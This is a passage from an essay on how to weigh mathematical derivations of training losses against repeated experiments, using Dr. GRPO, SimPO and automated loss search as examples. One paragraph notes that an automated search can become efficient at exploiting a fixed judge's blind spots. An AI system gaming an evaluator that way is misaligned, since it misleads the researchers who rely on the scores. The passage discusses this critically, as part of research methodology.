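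The next question is what the derivation predicts that a rival explanation doesn't. Suppose a derivation gives an outcome an 80% chance and the best rival explanation gives it 40%. If the outcome occurs, the odds favouring the derivation over its rival double. If it doesn't, they fall to a third of what they were. When both explanations give the outcome an 80% chance, the experiment can't distinguish them, even if the result fits the derivation well. Swamy and colleagues' test with two-word summaries had this problem, but the prediction that a second biased term would repair a biased KL penalty did not.

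The prediction also has to come before the result, since a researcher can fit a derivation to a known outcome. Publication dates give some indication of which came first, but it is better to record the prediction publicly before the training run, along with what result would count against it.

Lipton and Steinhardt's warning suggests another check. If deleting the derivation from the paper would leave the loss, the recommended settings and the predictions unchanged, the mathematics is probably decorative.

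The algebra behind Dr. GRPO does well on these questions. It predicts that removing one term will stop wrong answers from getting longer, which wouldn't happen if they grew only because the model was learning to reason at length. Researchers already knew about the growth but not what removing the term would do. The entropy derivation of SimPO does worse, since it came after SimPO's success and failed its first test on a new case.

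### When experiments become cheap

AI systems are reducing the resources many of these trials need, both by choosing experiments more efficiently, as in TasteVal, and by searching for new losses automatically. Another commenter on Perez's advice asks whether implementation speed still deserves so much weight now that anyone with an AI agent can run a series of experiments quickly. On this view, the hard part is keeping a sense of direction and recognising the useful results.

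When trials take little effort, a derivation is less useful for deciding which candidates to test first, since saving three trials matters less. Such trials also produce more false successes. Suppose an automated search tries 1,000 methods, of which ten work, and its test detects 80% of those but also passes 5% of the rest. About 58 methods pass, and only 14% of them work. If having a derivation multiplies the odds that a method works by 1.5, the chance for a passing method with one is about 20%. Without a derivation, passing the same test again on new seeds, with independent errors, raises the chance from 14% to 72%. Repeating the experiment is clearly the better use of effort if it takes little work.

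Repeating an experiment doesn't help when the test measures the wrong thing. If the same judge scores every run, it will overlook the same kinds of flaws each time, so a search can become very efficient at finding methods that exploit those oversights. A derivation could be more useful for designing the test, by identifying the assumption most likely to fail and a measurement that would reveal the failure.

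Models can now easily write derivations too, so having one is weaker evidence that a method works. In Xia and colleagues' search, part of the gain was credited to a new formula that was only another way of writing the standard deviation. *Can we safely automate alignment research* expresses the most optimism about automating work that people can check through experiments, formal methods or both. A computer can check each step of a formal proof, which rules out algebraic mistakes, but it can't establish that the assumptions describe a real model.

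Automated experiments would make it practical to test a derivation's assumptions and predictions separately from the method's final score. Researchers could record hundreds of predictions about the effects of changing a method's components, test them on increasingly capable models, and see whether the theory becomes less accurate as the models improve. If it did, they would have a warning before they reached systems that nobody can safely test.
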